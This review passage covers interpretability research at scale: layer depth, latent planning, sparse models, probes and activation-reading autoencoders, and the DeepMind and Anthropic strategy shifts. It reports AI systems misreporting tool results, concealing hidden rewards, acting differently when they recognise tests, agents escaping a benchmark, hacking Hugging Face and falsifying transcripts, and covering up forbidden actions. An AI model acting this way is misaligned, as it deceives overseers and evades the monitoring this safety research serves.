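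To find out whether deeper models do new kinds of computation, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 14B version, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $M$ to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's, and measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_{l} - M h^{\text{1.5B}}_{m} \rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_{l} \rVert} .$$

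Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle layer of one model corresponded to the middle layer of the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. If they are right, one description might cover several neighbouring layers, and explanations would not have to grow in proportion to depth. However, the test could miss a new mechanism that changed the residual stream only slightly, or only on rare tokens, because it would hardly affect the error.

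They also tested whether models use more layers on harder problems, but the average depth of the influential layers did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in a question. This is consistent with the Dallas circuit, because a two-step chain could easily fit into the first half of a model. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the result is not a fixed property of transformers.

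Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to four sizes of Qwen2.5. One of their measures is the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. On school maths problems, the chat versions gave these results:

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Switch at layer | Share of depth |
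|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 7B | 28 | 20 | 75% |
| 14B | 48 | 32 | 69% |
| 32B | 64 | 46 | 73% |

The switch happens at a stable fraction of the model's depth, which fits the idea of a stretched computation. But the number of layers before it more than doubles, from 20 to 46. If those are the layers that build on one another, a deeper model has more layers to explain, even if each does less. Other measures put the switch much later, at layer 58 or 60 of 64 in the largest model. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable, and one put the switch at layer 1 in a reasoning model but at about layer 22 in its close relatives. They found no consistent increase in effective depth on competition problems or in models trained to write long chains of thought.

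Later layers can change a model's prediction as well as refine it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first token required more depth than the rest. The depth a model uses can therefore vary from token to token, even if it does not increase with the difficulty of the problem.

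If most layers do similar work, as Liu and colleagues concluded, the algorithm would be easier to describe but its components would be harder to identify. If 20 layers each contribute a little to the same result, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and a search for the smallest circuit could return many different subsets. This may partly explain why repeated searches found less similar circuits in the larger Pythia models.

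### Abilities that small models lack

Comparing models of different sizes requires a task that even the smallest can do, which excludes abilities that only larger models have. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied an ability that appears as models grow. They gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

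The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its attribution graphs contained features for the planned word, "accountant", that activated features for saying "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made the model more likely to choose the wrong article. The 4B and 8B models had similar features, but far fewer of them were active when the models failed. Multiplying the strength of those features by five often corrected the mistake. A researcher who studied only the smallest models would not have found this mechanism, although the mid-sized models already had an unreliable version of it.

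Planning further ahead seems to require a still more capable model. Qwen3-14B produced a rhyme about 60% of the time when given the first line of a rhyming couplet. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, but the model did not reliably adapt the rest of the second line to the new rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does adapt the rest of the line.

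Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks, and that larger models plan in more situations. If so, a larger model has more mechanisms to explain, even if each one is no more complicated than those in a smaller model. Circuit studies of open models above 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few transcoders exist for large models.

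The evidence that model size adds little difficulty comes mainly from short tasks such as copying a word, choosing a name or recalling a capital city. Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, so the similarity they found across model sizes might not hold on those tasks. Nobody has published a circuit for the kind of competition problem that GPT-6 Astra solves without writing out its reasoning, and no small model can solve such a problem for comparison.

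## Methods that keep explanations short

A description of a circuit cannot be much shorter than the circuit itself, so some researchers try to keep explanations short by training models with small circuits. Others study ordinary models and either look for simpler parts in the weights or read what a model represents at one point in its computation, without tracing how it produced that representation. In the past year, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards this last approach.

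### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. They kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

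This reduces the growth in paths with depth. Suppose a model keeps the same number of nonzero weights but spreads them over matrices with 1,000 times as many entries. Its layers are then about 32 times as wide, and each neuron has about a thirty-second as many connections. A chain of $k$ weights has 32 times as many places to start but 32 times fewer choices at each step, so the number of chains falls by a factor of

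$$32^{\,k-1} .$$

For ten weights in a row, that is about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. The number of chains still grows exponentially with depth, but much more slowly.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only each circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

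The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The neurons and head channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might be able to find this circuit from the weights without having a task in mind.

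Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head attends about equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal for opening brackets, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation stays short for texts of any length because the first head applies one simple rule to all the tokens.

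Even this circuit was harder to isolate than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best dense models. They would like to reach the ability of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, but had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its circuits, but they still expect complex behaviours to produce very large circuits, and accept that some may have no simple description.

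A sparse model explains an existing dense model only if the two work in the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to ensure this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between it and a dense model before every attention and MLP layer. In a test on a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, so it is unclear how well the translation would work across 80 layers. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important range of texts, such as those involving deception, instead of trying to cover everything a large model can do.

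### Looking for simple parts in the weights

A July follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether a single weight can be explained. It tests a sparse model that writes code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia 70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense models, and a weight of zero needs no explanation. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so labelling every weight would still leave their interactions to explain.

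Parameter decomposition looks for comparable units in models that already exist. Where a sparse autoencoder splits up activations, this method splits a weight matrix $W$ into simpler matrices:

$$W = \sum_c W_c .$$

Training favours simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Gao and colleagues cite two 2025 versions of this method, one by Braun and colleagues and one by Bushnaq and colleagues. If the components add up exactly to the original weights, there is no remainder that would need an error node.

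With this approach, one description of a component could apply throughout a long text, because the weights stay the same even though activations change with every token. Researchers would still have to work out which components were active at each token and how they affected one another. The two 2025 papers tested their methods mainly on toy networks, so their results give little indication of how many components a large model would need.

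### Probes and activation oracles

Many questions about a model do not require a circuit. A developer may only want to know whether the model has recognised a request as harmful, and for that it can be enough to read the activations at one layer. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier such as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) ,$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property they care about, train the probe on some of them and check it on the rest.

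A probe doesn't get more complex as a model gets deeper, because it reads an activation without tracing the paths that led to it. With a residual stream of 8,000 dimensions, it needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, far fewer than the forward pass. Its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but so does the number of false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000, it will raise about eight false alarms in an output of 78,000 tokens.

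A probe can detect a property without showing how the model computed it or whether later layers use it. It can also learn a different property that correlates with the intended one. For example, a probe trained on lies from political speeches and true statements from encyclopedias may detect whether a text is political rather than whether it is a lie.

Activation oracles, as Karvonen and colleagues call them, are language models trained to take another model's activations as input. They are more flexible because they answer questions in words. Researchers train them on questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activations. For example, researchers might record activations from a conversation whose system prompt sets a secret word, ask the oracle for the word and train it on the correct answer. They can then test the oracle on questions it has not seen.

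Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out the limit of this training. Researchers often want to ask what a model privately suspects or intends, but they can supply correct answers only about what a text contains. The oracle therefore has to generalise from questions about the text to questions about the model.

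### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, removed the need for correct answers. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it describes an activation in ordinary prose instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The two train together to minimise

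$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction.

Untrained verbalisers produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts behind the activations. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. They measured accuracy as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions captured:

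$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. This was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, they mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began writing in it. They also suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker of English. This clue helped the researchers find the cause without tracing any path through the layers. In some of the training data, someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

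In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result when it gave its answer. The researchers knew what to look for from a description of one state, so they could check a single graph instead of searching through many.

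They also tested whether the descriptions identify something that affects the model's behaviour. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the original activation at that one token:

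$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} .$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

Adding a direction for "mouse" might simply make that word more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. In it, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd answers became more common. Adding a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit named no number, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose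 its answer.

This method avoids tracing the layers below, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. It still needs a lot of computation per token, because the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes. If each description takes 200 tokens, describing every position in a 78,000-token output means generating about 16 million tokens. Resampling from every sentence of the same output would take around 10 billion.

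### Why a plausible description can be false

The training objective rewards descriptions that help rebuild an activation, whether or not they are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the autoencoder a text about Korean historical records, its output included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular royal chronicle. The claim may still have helped the reconstructor, because it correctly indicates the subject and period. False details were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training.

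Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

All of these checks compare a description with a text that anyone can read. A claim that the model suspects something or plans to deceive cannot be checked this way, and the patterns may not carry over to it. The same limitation applies to other tests, in which the autoencoders improved during training at recovering facts such as a user's occupation. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all of those tests. Passing them therefore does not meet the standard that testingthewaters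 proposed for neuron labels, that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt.

Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning, because paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is encouraging because the two models could in principle have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader would miss.

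An explanation can score well on reconstruction and still miss or misstate a particular fact. An FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and a rare but dangerous intention could lie in that fifth. A true description can also mislead if it reports something the model represents but does not use. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts a monitor is meant to detect.

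Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this problem most carefully when they studied whether Opus 4.6 knows it is being tested. In a blackmail scenario much like the one with the email assistant, the model did not blackmail anyone or mention a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they changed how likely it was to suspect a test. The descriptions referred to testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a scenario more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track suspicion on average, but it does not confirm the description of any single conversation.

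A long text makes such a measurement harder. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and counted the model as aware in that conversation if at least one description mentioned a test. If only 1% of tokens showed signs of suspicion, a sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time.

### Letting AI agents do the reading

Other language models can easily process thousands of prose descriptions. In the study of test awareness, a language model graded every description. Two of the researchers graded 186 by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. This agreement rate measures whether the model interpreted the descriptions correctly, not whether the descriptions were right.

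Agents can also run a whole investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and asked it to find the root cause. Agents with access to activation descriptions succeeded more often than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused the misbehaviour. Because the test has a known right answer, it is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of a graph. However, a deliberately implanted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

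Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. The agent based its choices on automatically generated descriptions of each neuron and the passages that activated it. The neurons it chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, and so did neurons chosen by a simple similarity search.

Automation helps most as texts get longer, since nobody can read 78,000 graphs. Transluce's automated system recovered the Dallas circuit without human labels, so agents can do the routine part of this work. They are less reliable when small differences matter, as with the similar features that Claude Opus 4.7 could hardly tell apart. Errors also accumulate over a graph. If each label independently has a 95% chance of being correct, there is only about a 6% chance that every label in a pruned graph of 55 nodes is correct.

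Gao and colleagues suspect that automation is limited by the lack of simple parts for the agents to describe. If so, better agents would still benefit from sparser models.

None of these methods helps without access to the activations. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to edit those transcripts, and the investigators found some successful falsification in about 7% of those they evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and neither of the two long reports on the incident mentions its activations.

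### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. It starts with the simplest method that might work, even if that method isn't mechanistic interpretability.

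One of its reasons directly concerns the growth of models and texts. In a passage that Henry quotes, the team writes that most existing techniques struggle with behaviours that involve "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought". Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach to the team, although Nanda and colleagues do not rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda had already become pessimistic earlier that year. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him reports that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

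Another reason would apply equally to a shallow model with a short prompt. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell from a given score how useful the features were, and practical tests often gave disappointing results. For example, the team had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it generally did not.

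Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with test awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did not need to explain how the model recognised a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names this as one of the cases that influenced his thinking.

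Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has progressed well and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

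Lindsey's concern about written reasoning is closely tied to serial depth. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who read only its text will miss more of its reasoning. Doing more steps internally makes each forward pass harder to explain, and also makes it more urgent to inspect the model's internals. Reading activations directly is a compromise that can recover some of the unwritten steps without explaining the mechanism that produced them.

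The rest of the case for the change is about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A team could have good reason to work on that question first even if full reverse engineering were making steady progress. So the two changes of strategy are weaker evidence than they may seem that full explanations are difficult.

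### Researchers who still aim for full explanations

Some readers of DeepMind's announcement thought the change was a mistake. One argued on the Alignment Forum that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. Interpretability methods require more resources than testing a model from outside, so if researchers judge both by the same practical results, they will keep the methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding.

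Goodfire is the most prominent group still trying to explain whole networks, on the view that neurons are already mostly readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In research on individual weights, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* instead treats sparse models as a place to develop methods now, for use on ordinary models once someone finds the right way to divide up their weights.

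In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the aim that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A good enough set of monitors could do this without a full account of any circuit, so his aim is closer to the new strategy than to the old one. But in December 2026, Anthropic's team still did not consider its activation-reading tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
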